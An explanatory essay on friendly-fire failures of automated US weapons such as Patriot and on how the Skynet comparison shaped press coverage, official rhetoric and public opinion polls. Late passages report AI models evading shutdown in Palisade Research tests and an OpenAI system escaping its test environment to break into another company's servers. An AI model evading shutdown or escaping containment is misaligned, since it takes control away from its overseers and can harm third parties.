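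But the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. One 2004 press account in the AI Incident Database calls the crew inexperienced, but the inquiry says they were fully trained. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, and less on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry judged too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from this mistake.

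The Cove, an Australian Army journal, compares the accident to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes happened to line up. The comparison is fair, but some of the holes were much easier to foresee than others. Although nobody could have predicted that this aircraft's IFF would fail that night, it was quite predictable that IFF would fail on some aircraft, and the crew's procedures treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy.

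### The second aircraft and the 4,000-to-1 ratio

About ten days later, in early April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's (2004) report on the American military investigation. A better connection might have saved the Tornado, because the battery that hit it had been nearly alone, but having several people check a target offers little protection if they are all looking at similar data.

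In a third incident, an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, thinking it was an enemy missile site. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the pilot then bombed the battery's radar.

The Pentagon asked its advisory committee, the Defense Science Board, to review Patriot's performance. The full report is classified, but in a public summary the Board judged the system a substantial success overall (Defense Science Board, 2005). Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board was confident that they stopped eight and thought they probably stopped the ninth. None of the nine did any damage.

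The Board first blamed the shootdowns on the encrypted IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that the links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were much weaker than people assumed. Finally, it criticised how crews operated Patriot. The procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but crews faced nothing like that in the Iraq war.

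In 30 days, Patriot crews faced nine threatening missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy, which helps to explain why an apparently reliable system can be dangerous. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot down about four friendly aircraft, even though the computer was right about 99.99 per cent of the flights. In a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same computer would hardly ever raise a false alarm.

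The losses were two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The Board expected something like this, because Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and even a very rare failure would eventually kill someone.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it. Operators learn to rely on a system that is usually right, and checking takes time and attention that they may need for something else. Following the computer is also easier to defend than overruling it, particularly when an operator who overrules it wrongly could be killed by a missile.

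The Patriot cases are often cited as examples of automation bias, but the label fits them only in part. The crew that shot down the Tornado did check the computer's classification, by querying the aircraft's IFF. The computer had already counted the lack of a reply as evidence for that classification, so the check could tell them little new. They had a minute to decide, no good link to anyone who knew better, and a symbol that, if correct, meant they were about to be hit. Trusting the display was reasonable in that position. Much of the bias was in the training and procedures, which officers far from the battery had written before the war.

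The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to match. SpaceNews summarised the finding as Patriot having been given too much autonomy, which is a fair reading of part of the Board's advice. But an operator who is given only a veto will probably use it badly. He also needs some information that did not come through the same computer, enough time to think about it, and commanders who will not punish him for a delay that turns out to be unnecessary. The Board also wanted repairs to IFF and the data links, which would do more to provide that information than another control would.

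More human control also carries a risk, because people on the ground may die if a crew hesitates over a real ballistic missile. The Board expected Patriot crews in future wars to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time, with more decisions to make and less time for each. It also wanted crews to supervise more closely and have more control over major actions, but its public summary does not explain how they would find the time. The same difficulty arose again with AI-assisted targeting in the 2020s.

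In 2012 the Board complained that the military was using too little autonomy, mostly in jobs like landing and route planning, where a mistake is less likely to cause friendly fire. The complaint was therefore less of a reversal than it sounds.

### Guns over the bases and a helicopter near Washington

The Army also put Phalanx, the Navy's automatic gun, on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. These arrive within seconds, so the case for automating most of the work was as strong as it had been at sea. But firing was riskier on land, because helicopters flew over the bases all day and rounds that missed could fall on people living nearby. To reduce the danger to residents, the Army used ammunition that destroys itself in the air. Helicopters faced the same danger that Patriot had posed to friendly aircraft, but at shorter range and with even less time to prevent a mistake.

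On 2 August 2010, Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight (FlightGlobal, 2010). The aircraft's software should have brought it back to base automatically. Instead it flew about 23 miles the wrong way, into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, after about half an hour according to IEEE Spectrum. By then the military had nearly sent fighters to intercept the aircraft.

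The Navy blamed a software fault, which an admiral called a "software logic flaw", for letting the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted flights while it fixed the software. The Register (2010) reported that an operator's action had also contributed. The fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since late 2006, which is not very long for finding rare faults, particularly in software that takes over only when the radio link fails.

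The Fire Scout's software did not work as its programmers intended, and SWORDS had bad wiring and an overheated motor. Patriot's case was worse because its software worked roughly as intended, so nobody had reason to think it was malfunctioning, and the crew had orders to act on its output. None of these machines had aims of its own or software for forming them, so investigators could explain each failure by faulty parts, badly chosen rules and the people who trusted them.

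## How did Skynet become the name for the fear?

Skynet comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which the American military trusts a computer network with its defences and the network turns on humanity. Unlike the machines that failed in Iraq and Maryland, Skynet has aims of its own. By 2009 journalists were comparing real drones and armed robots to the machines in the films. Pentagon leaders made the same comparison in the 2010s, and in July 2026 people applied the name to an AI system that had no weapons.

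### The plot and the fears in it

In the first film, a soldier from the future explains how the war began. A company called Cyberdyne Systems built computers for the commands in charge of America's nuclear bombers and air defences. The military connected these computers to everything and let them run it all. The network grew intelligent, decided that all humans were a threat, including those on its own side, and started a nuclear war.

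In *Terminator 2* (1991), Cyberdyne's computers go into stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, which takes over strategic defence from people on 4 August 1997. It learns fast and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russians will fire back at the United States. Three billion people die, according to an Associated Press article published by WTOP in July 2026. Skynet then hunts the survivors with flying "hunter-killers" and Terminators, robots that look human.

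A Terminator is a robot soldier sent to kill a particular person, and Skynet is the command system that sends it. Writers on military robots often use the two names interchangeably, although a sentry gun that shoots the wrong person has little in common with a network that commands a country's nuclear weapons.

The plot combines at least four fears, which do not depend on each other.

| Fear | In the films | What it would take in reality |
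|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Congress and the military give strategic decisions to a computer | People who choose to do so |
| Speed | Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond | Software that acts before an operator can step in |
| Self-preservation | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | Software that works against its own shutdown, for whatever reason |
| Hostility | Skynet treats all people as enemies | Software that forms the aim of harming people |

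By 2009 the American military had used Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun, for decades, and the Air Force was planning for machines that would make decisions in micro- or nanoseconds. No American plan called for a weapon that would resist or hate its operators. The comparison with Skynet could therefore seem reasonable or ridiculous, depending on whether a reader was thinking of a machine trusted with fast decisions or of one that turns on its operators.

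American defence plans had attracted film references before Skynet. Reynolds (2023) recalls in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence project, became associated with *Star Wars*. David Parnas, who sat on the project's computing panel, resigned in 1985 because he did not think anyone could trust its software. *The Terminator* had come out the year before, but Parnas was worried that the software would fail, not that it would rebel as Skynet does.

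### Drones, a book and a fourth film

In 2009 a film, a book and an essay brought the Terminator films and military robots together. *Terminator Salvation*, the fourth film, came out in May and was set during the war against the machines, which the earlier films had mostly shown in glimpses. P. W. Singer, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, published *Wired for War*, a book on military robots. That spring Common Dreams published *Terminator Planet*, an essay by Tom Engelhardt that compared America's drones to the hunter-killers in the first film.

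Engelhardt knew that most of the drones were unarmed and that even the armed ones were not very advanced. Their crews sat at old-fashioned computers and might need up to 17 steps to fire a missile. His main complaint was about the people using them. He argued that Americans liked to identify with John Connor, the human hero of the films, but looked like the terminators to people living under the Predators.

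This is a different fear from the one in the films. A drone crew that kills the wrong family still controls its aircraft, and requiring a human to approve each attack would not have addressed Engelhardt's concern. He also worried that by 2020 drones might choose their victims themselves, as drone enthusiasts were predicting. The essay's title covers both worries, so readers can easily mistake his evidence about remote-controlled drones for evidence about autonomous ones.

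In *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009), Singer argued against the common view, which he called almost a cliché, that Iraq and Afghanistan had shown how little technology would matter in future wars. He compared the drones of 2009 to the Model T Ford and thought they would only get more advanced. Engelhardt called this remark the most chilling line yet about drone warfare.

Many of Singer's questions had nothing to do with rebellion. In *History and Ethics of Military Robots*, Schneier quotes an article adapted from the book. The article discusses a pilot who attacked Canadian troops by mistake and blamed the fog of war. A hearing found him guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer then asks who would have been accountable if the aircraft had been autonomous. The officer names the programmers, the squadron's commander and the commander who authorised its use as possibilities,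 but military lawyers were not sure.

Singer's larger claims got more attention. Common Dreams' *The Age of the Killer Robot is No Longer a Sci-Fi Fantasy* (2010) quotes him calling the move to autonomy one of the most fundamental changes in the history of war. It also gives a practical reason for the change, which is that robots would make their own decisions under a predetermined code when insurgents jammed the signal. Those decisions need not include whom to shoot, as with drones that lose their radio link.

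Other writers started from real deaths. Knight (2009), in *March of the terminators*, opens with young soldiers at an exercise for 5,000 troops, moments before a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre cannons malfunctions. The accident, in South Africa in October 2007, killed nine soldiers and wounded 14. In his subheading, Knight asks what happens when robots "turn their guns on us". As with the story about SWORDS, the Army's gun-carrying robot in Iraq, this wording makes a malfunction sound intentional, although the South African gun did kill people.

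### What the Navy paid for and what the newspapers printed

The best-documented case of the Skynet comparison outgrowing its source is *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study of more than 100 pages by three academics at California Polytechnic State University. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for it. The study was meant to guide research on autonomous weapons and explicitly not to "encumber" it. The academics feared a public backlash like the one that had held up genetically modified foods, and thought the Pentagon was risking one. They found that the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap* of 2007 did not contain the word "ethics".

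*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* lists *Terminator* alongside films such as *Wall-E* and *Iron Man* under the heading "Public perceptions". It argues that decades of such films had made people unusually sensitive to the risks of robots, "whether or not those concerns are actually justified or plausible", and that the industry should therefore expect close scrutiny.

They did discuss all four of the plot's fears, but in less dramatic forms. On delegation, they observed that Phalanx already seemed to make attack decisions without a person looking at the target. They asked how strictly armies should apply the usual requirement for human "eyes on target", and suggested that a well-tested identification program might stand in for a person's eyes. On speed, they recalled the 2003 blackout, when one fallen tree set off computer-initiated power cuts across the eastern United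 States and Canada, leaving almost no time for anyone to stop them. They thought autonomous weapons might start a deadly chain of events just as quickly.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had suggested that robots, which have no instinct to save themselves, could hold their fire more readily than soldiers. Lin and colleagues replied that a robot might cost anything from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that an enemy who captured one intact could reprogram it, so its owners might want it to defend itself. They saw a similar problem with a "kill switch", which the enemy might learn to use. This is perhaps the most useful part of their discussion, because it shows how a machine that isn't self-aware could end up resisting people who try to stop it, simply because its designers worried more about capture than about losing control.

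A passage titled "Robots running amok" discussed hostile robots. Hacking, in which a hostile person takes control of an armed robot, seemed possible in the near term. Robots that manufacture other robots, or evolve until they escape their programming, did not seem possible "for quite some time".

The university released the study on 2 February 2009. The press release, Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), lists programming approaches, legal responsibility, accidental deaths and proliferation among the study's topics and does not mention any film. Two weeks later The Times of London ran a story by Leo Lewis, published online as Times Online's *Military's Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code* (2009). Lewis wrote that the study's "stark warning" included discussion of a Terminator-style scenario in which robots turn on their masters.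 His description was defensible, since the study has a passage on robots running amok, but it moved a minor topic to the top of the story.

His article also had duller, better-founded material. The blog post *Military Robots* (2009) quotes a passage about the danger of a "rush to market" and the goals Congress had set for unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. Such a rush was a central worry for Lin and colleagues, who thought deadlines would encourage bad design, but few of the headlines that followed were about deadlines.

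Newser summarised Lewis's story for American readers the same day in *Killer Robots Pose Danger to Humans* (2009). A day later, Mick (2009) wrote in *New Navy-funded Report Warns of War Robots Going "Terminator"* that greater intelligence might make it harder to keep robots from turning on their masters. Fox News reported that experts were warning of a "'Terminator'-Style Military-Robot Rebellion". io9 joked in *Robots Must Study To Be Warriors, Claim US Navy* that the study might be part of a marketing game for the films.

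A week after the first story, Oneindia's *US army robots may wage a war against the entire world* (2009) reported that Navy officials had warned that robots might take over the world. The story came from an Indian news agency, which took some quotations from the Daily Star, a British tabloid. Professors, not Navy officials, wrote the underlying report, and their passage on runaway robots put the science-fiction version far in the future.

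Several of these stories relied on the study's remark that it is a misconception to think robots will do only what people program them to do. The remark refers to the difficulty of predicting complex software. Teams write programs of millions of lines, nobody knows the whole program, and its parts interact in ways nobody has tested. A robot that learns is even harder to predict, because if engineers knew what it would learn, they could program that in. The remark sounds like a warning of mutiny when it appears next to a picture of a Terminator.

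Newspapers were already using the Terminator image before the study by Lin and colleagues appeared. Nearly three weeks before the date on the study, a Telegraph article, *DOD wants to build ethical Terminators?* (Shipman, 2008), described the Army and Navy as hiring ethicists to prevent an "amoral Terminator-style killing machine". Lin and colleagues hoped that discussing ethics early would prevent a backlash, but in the short run their study seems to have given newspapers an official-looking source for a story they already wanted to print.

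### A critic who did not want the comparison

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons. In August 2009 British newspapers reported his call for international discussion and arms control. He thought the weapons would make wars more common and kill more civilians. The newspaper story began with "'Terminator'-style machines", and a member of a martial-arts forum reposted it under the title *Skynet Is Getting Closer Everyday* (2009), which turned his warning about civilian deaths into one about Skynet.

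Sharkey rejected the comparison. He had spent six months reading Air Force plans, and told an interviewer for Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not super-intelligent robots taking over the world. On this view, a weapon is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough, which is nearly the opposite of the fear of Skynet.

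Jokes also kept the comparison alive. When the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter strayed towards Washington in 2010, one headline described it as resisting "Its Human Oppressors", according to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*. The magazine pointed out that the aircraft was unarmed and far from intelligent enough to rebel, but used the episode to open an article about whether the military was giving its machines too much power.

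### Officials take up the image

The Pentagon also wrote fiction about autonomous weapons. The Nation's 2012 essay *A Drone-Eat-Drone World* describes a scenario from the Pentagon's roadmap for 2011 to 2036. In the 2030s, rebels off West Africa use a stolen robot submarine to tamper with an oil pipeline. American commanders set limits for an imaginary drone, the MQ-1000, and let it operate within them. It finds and shoots down an enemy drone by itself. By choosing another machine as the target, the planners avoided the harder problem of telling fighters from civilians.

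The real aircraft were far behind. In February 2012 an Air Force general said that the service had no near-term plans to invest in the MQ-X, the advanced drone that the same roadmap listed as its future. The Air Force's scientific advisers thought that modern air defences would quickly destroy most of the existing Predators and Reapers. The Nation also pointed out that, unlike in the films, there was no Skynet, and the president, his intelligence officials and military officers decided whom the drones would kill.

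In 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest-ranking American officer, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that had artificial intelligence and could kill, and what adversaries would do with such technology. WTOP describes the conundrum as the problem of machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules.

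Selva was mostly talking about delegation. His machine has "no conscience", but it has no desires either, and a government still decides whether to use it. His question about its mind is harder to interpret. If he meant that commanders could not predict what the software would do, he shared Lin and colleagues' worry about large programs and learning, but the film reference makes it sound as if the machine might be hiding something.

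Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the Terminators decide faster, even if badly. Work was promoting the Third Offset, a strategy for staying ahead of Russia and China through new technology. Reynolds thinks references like his encourage people to imagine a world in which "they" have Terminators and "we" do not, and so to see faster weapons development as the way to be safe.

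Work's question is serious, but it leaves out the harm bad decisions would do to the rival. A country whose machines fire quickly but wrongly will destroy some of its own aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003 with a system that was nearly always right. Speed may still win a fight where whoever shoots first survives, but it would matter less in a long campaign, where mistakes add up.

Work rejected the comparison between American weapons and Skynet. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes his interview with The New York Times that October, in which he complained of "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet". He said the Pentagon imagined something more like Iron Man, the comic-book hero in a powered suit, and that a man would always be in the loop for decisions about life and death.

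After he left office, Work told the Center for Public Integrity that people could not keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". The two statements are compatible if the delegated tasks, such as sorting sensor data or blocking a cyberattack, do not include killing. But the speed argument applies at least as strongly to shooting, and Work worried about Terminators because they would make that decision faster than an American could.

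The image became routine in the trade press. Defense News' *The US Navy says it's doing its best to avoid a Terminator* (2019) reported that the Navy would try to prevent Skynet while continuing to field more capable robots. Around 2024 an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, opened with the plot of the first film and ended by suggesting that Skynet might become real within half a century. It argued that nobody could hold the technology back for long, just as the naval treaty of 1922 had delayed an arms race by only about a decade. Engelhardt had used the films to make Americans uneasy about their drones, but in these later pieces they helped to present autonomous weapons as something the United States could hardly avoid.

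### The programme that really had the name

In 2015 the public learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, had a programme called SKYNET. NDTV credits the disclosure to Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The programme was a surveillance tool, not a weapon. The agency used phone metadata (call records such as who rang whom, when and from where, but not what was said) to follow the movements and calls of suspected terrorists.

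One of its targets was a journalist for Al Jazeera. This is not very surprising, because a reporter who interviews militants may travel and make phone calls much as their associates do.

Software that searches a whole population's phone records for a few terrorists has the same difficulty as the Patriot computer that monitored thousands of friendly flights for a handful of missiles. As an invented example, suppose a program scores 50 million phone users, of whom 1,000 are terrorists, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. Even if it finds every terrorist, about 50,000 of the 51,000 people it flags, or 98 per cent, will be innocent.

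Whether this matters depends on how people use the list. Analysts could use it to decide whose records to examine next, and discard most of the names. If officers treated it as a list of people to attack, they would kill mostly innocent people. NDTV describes surveillance, not attacks, and a flag in such a system does not show that anyone fired a missile because of it. Establishing that would require knowing what evidence officers had when they approved a particular strike.

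Snowden told Wired magazine about a second programme, MonsterMind, a defensive network that he claimed could launch retaliatory strikes. If it could do so without human approval, it resembled the fictional Skynet more closely than the programme named Skynet did.

Scores for individual people later became part of targeting. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Israel's Lavender software ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user responded that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers. Lavender is more like the NSA's programme than the Skynet of the film, because it too produces lists of suspects for people to act on.

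### "Skynet Day"

By 2015 the comparison was also spreading from weapons to artificial intelligence in general. *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) responded to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who had warned that machines, whether or not the military built them, might one day become self-aware and harm humanity.

Researchers became able to test AI models for self-preservation, which had seemed the most cinematic part of the plot. In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, told several OpenAI models that they were about to be shut down. According to NDTV, o3 evaded the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, Codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in one. The tests took place in a controlled environment. They do not show that the models feared anything, since a model that has learned to finish its tasks may treat being switched off as an obstacle.

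"Skynet Day" is the nickname for 22 July 2026. An AI system at OpenAI had escaped its test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The Associated Press article explaining the nickname says the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

By then people were using the name for software far removed from weapons. The system was a commercial product under test, no army had given it authority, and it did not select anyone to kill. People thought of Skynet because the software had acted in a way its makers had not anticipated and could not at first contain. In 2009 journalists had compared guns and drones to Skynet, although those weapons could not act in this way.

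Cameron still connects the story with weapons. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that he thought the weaponization of AI was the biggest danger, because people would be unable to de-escalate.

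## Does the comparison with Skynet inform or mislead?

The comparison with Skynet both informs and misleads. Skynet resembles real American weapons in that people have delegated decisions to both, and both act very fast. But no American weapon is known to have resisted its operators or wanted to harm them. Surveys since 2013 also give little support to the common suspicion that Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of films they have seen.

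### What the films leave out

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, was struck by how much the Terminator films influenced the debate. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, he wonders whether people would fear autonomous lethal machines at all without the films.

Reynolds worries more about what the films make people overlook. Software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets looks nothing like a Terminator, but it already affects who gets killed. His examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing data with AI, and a claim by the company Palantir that its software informed targeting in Ukraine. He also cites David Benson, who taught strategy at an Air Force school, on the "unreasonably lofty expectations" that fiction can create. The films may therefore mislead enthusiasts too, since an officer who expects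 a robot to see as well as a Terminator is likely to trust a mediocre target-recognition program too much.

The American war with Iran illustrates this argument. In February 2026, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them young children. According to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), in much of the early American coverage, journalists asked whether Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had helped select the school as a target. The question was reasonable, but officers were responsible for checking the target whether or not Claude had helped select it.

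Mother Jones also compares two polls. In Politico's, more than 60 per cent of Americans said AI was at least moderately likely to kill us all. In the other, by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 per cent had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war. Warnings about AI companies had filled the news that week, and most people never follow how an army picks its targets, so this gap may not be due to the films.

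### What people get from them

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, worried mainly that AI would take his job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also mentioned the Terminator films, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to that. He didn't know where AI would end up and felt he could do nothing to control it. This is a fair description of losing control, and it required no technical knowledge. In the same poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

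Bareis and Bächle observe that imagined futures can convey expert knowledge to journalists, policymakers and the public. People apply the vague term "autonomous weapon" to anything from a drone to a computer virus, and they fill the gaps with imagination. Bareis and Bächle's 2025 volume treats such visions as part of the subject because they can attract investment and shape policy even when they are wrong. It includes a chapter about fiction, written by the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan. Reynolds also accepts that invented scenarios can help military analysts break out of fixed ways of thinking.

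It is harder to show that the films put autonomous weapons on the political agenda. The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought that the phrase "killer robots" affected media coverage of the campaign for a ban, but not public opinion of the weapons (Carpenter on the campaign's language). That is some evidence that a vivid phrase gets attention, but it does not show that governments would have ignored the subject without one.

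Two other political scientists, Daniel and Musgrave, have suggested how fiction could affect political views. In an abstract reprinted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy* (2018), they propose that people build "synthetic experiences" from stories and use them to understand the real world, rather than discarding the fiction and keeping the facts. If so, viewers of *The Terminator* might draw on the film, perhaps without noticing, when a pollster asks about real weapons.

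### Two surveys and an argument about them

In May 2013 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that 55 per cent opposed the trend towards using them, including 39 per cent who opposed it strongly, while 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent not sure. On a second question, 53 per cent supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill, and 19 per cent opposed it. The margin of error was 3.6 points.

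Carpenter also varied the wording of the questions. Some people read about "robotic weapons" and others about "lethal robots". The second question either named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The wording made no real difference, and Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear rather than creating one.

Her test shows that changing a few words in a question has little effect on the answers, but it cannot show where the fear came from, because someone who has seen *The Terminator* can think of it when reading either version. Neither version of the first question used the words "killer robots", so it was a weak test of that phrase's effect.

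In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, tested how firm this opposition was. He asked some people simply whether they supported autonomous weapons, and 48 per cent opposed them while 38 per cent supported them. Others first read about a military situation. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives, and others read that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

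Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience. In their case for a ban, campaigners had cited the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a practice.

In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people only reasons to approve of the weapons. None of his scenarios had them killing civilians or going out of control. If she had told people that the weapons would turn on their masters, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. She also argued that conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule looks useful, so the fact that a few people give way does not prove that there is no rule.

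Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know whether they would still oppose them after hearing the arguments politicians were likely to make. He added that people who dislike all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, and that researchers cannot identify such people with a plain question.

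The two sets of results are compatible, because Carpenter measured a first reaction and Horowitz measured how easily it changes in one direction. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so his percentages are a poor guide to the whole country, but the comparison between his groups is still useful. Neither tested the influence of films. Still, if most opponents expected the machines to rebel, a promise to protect American troops should not have reassured many of them. Horowitz's result suggests that at least some people had more ordinary doubts.

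### Testing the films directly

Kevin Young and Carpenter tried to measure the effect of science fiction in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had films in mind when they gave those views. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

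Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most dedicated viewers. Only a few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it has limits. Asking people whether they have seen *The Terminator* is a much weaker reminder of the film than watching it. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The experimenters could not control which films people had watched over their lives, so the link among keen viewers may arise because people who already distrust machines enjoy films about them. Nearly everyone in America also knows roughly what a Terminator is,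 so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

Young and Carpenter infer that most of the opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. Their results fit that explanation but cannot exclude a small influence of fiction that almost everybody shares. Fiction seems able to change political attitudes in other ways. In three experiments, *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action. Contrary to what many had expected, the stories did not reduce trust in politics.

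### Polls since 2025

Gallup asked Americans about AI-enabled autonomous weapons, then about a case in which other countries had developed them first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, gives the results, which Axios reported in September 2025 in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. On 25 February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults whether the country should research such weapons, deploy them or do neither (*Flash Survey*, 2026). In March, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults about the military using AI to select targets (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

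| Survey | Subject of the question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | The trend towards autonomous weapons | 55% | 26% |
| Horowitz, 2016 | Autonomous weapons, with no context | 48% | 38% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 48% | 39% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | The same, if other countries do so first | 32% | 53% |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Deploying AI-controlled weapons | 62% | 21% |
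| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | AI selecting military targets | 51% | 36% |

The survey questions differ too much to show a trend. For example, most of the 62 per cent against deployment still wanted research, and a weapon that selects targets with AI may still need a person's approval to fire. The Gallup result resembles Horowitz's in that majority or plurality opposition to the weapons can turn into support once people imagine a rival having them.

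Americans agree much more on the role humans should play. In the Morning Consult poll, 79 per cent wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. An advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), found 66 per cent in favour of military safeguards against AI, but its question covered both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so someone who objected only to surveillance would also have had to answer yes.

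The opponents' ages do not fit the film explanation very well. In the Quinnipiac University poll, adults born from 1997 onwards opposed AI target selection by 69 to 24 per cent, while those born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47 to 32. The youngest group was born after the first two Terminator films came out, but this is only weak evidence, since they have had plenty of chances to see those films and many others like them.

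For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, in January 2026. They asked respondents how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Respondents in every country gave the lowest ratings to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Yet people who saw greater risks in AI, including loss of control and threats to humanity, were slightly more supportive of military AI in general and of this system.

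If fear of Skynet were behind most of the opposition to military AI, one would expect people who see AI as dangerous to be less supportive of its military use, but the survey found that they were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people conclude their own country had better have AI before an enemy does. A single survey cannot establish that explanation, but the result is at least a reason not to treat fear of AI and opposition to military AI as the same thing.

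Opponents' stated reasons also have little to do with rebellion. According to Amnesty International USA, a 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that two-thirds of opponents were concerned that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent that the weapons would be unaccountable. More recently, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that telling people about targeting risks affected their support, so they can evidently take ordinary failures into account when told about them. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

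### How close are the real weapons to Skynet?

The comparison is most useful for understanding delegation. Phalanx and Patriot crews gave a computer one job in one place, whereas the government in *Terminator 2* gives Skynet control of the whole country's strategic defence. The film also presents delegation as a single public decision by Congress, while in the Patriot units it came about through training and procedures, which attract far less attention than a vote.

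Militaries can also delegate the preparation for a decision while leaving the decision to a person. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators in May 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But Mother Jones quotes a Military Times report that the Pentagon's Maven system used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. If both accounts are accurate, a person still approved each attack but relied on work done largely by software.

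The comparison with Skynet is also fairly accurate about speed. A Phalanx can fire before its operator has time to react, and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had only about a minute to react.

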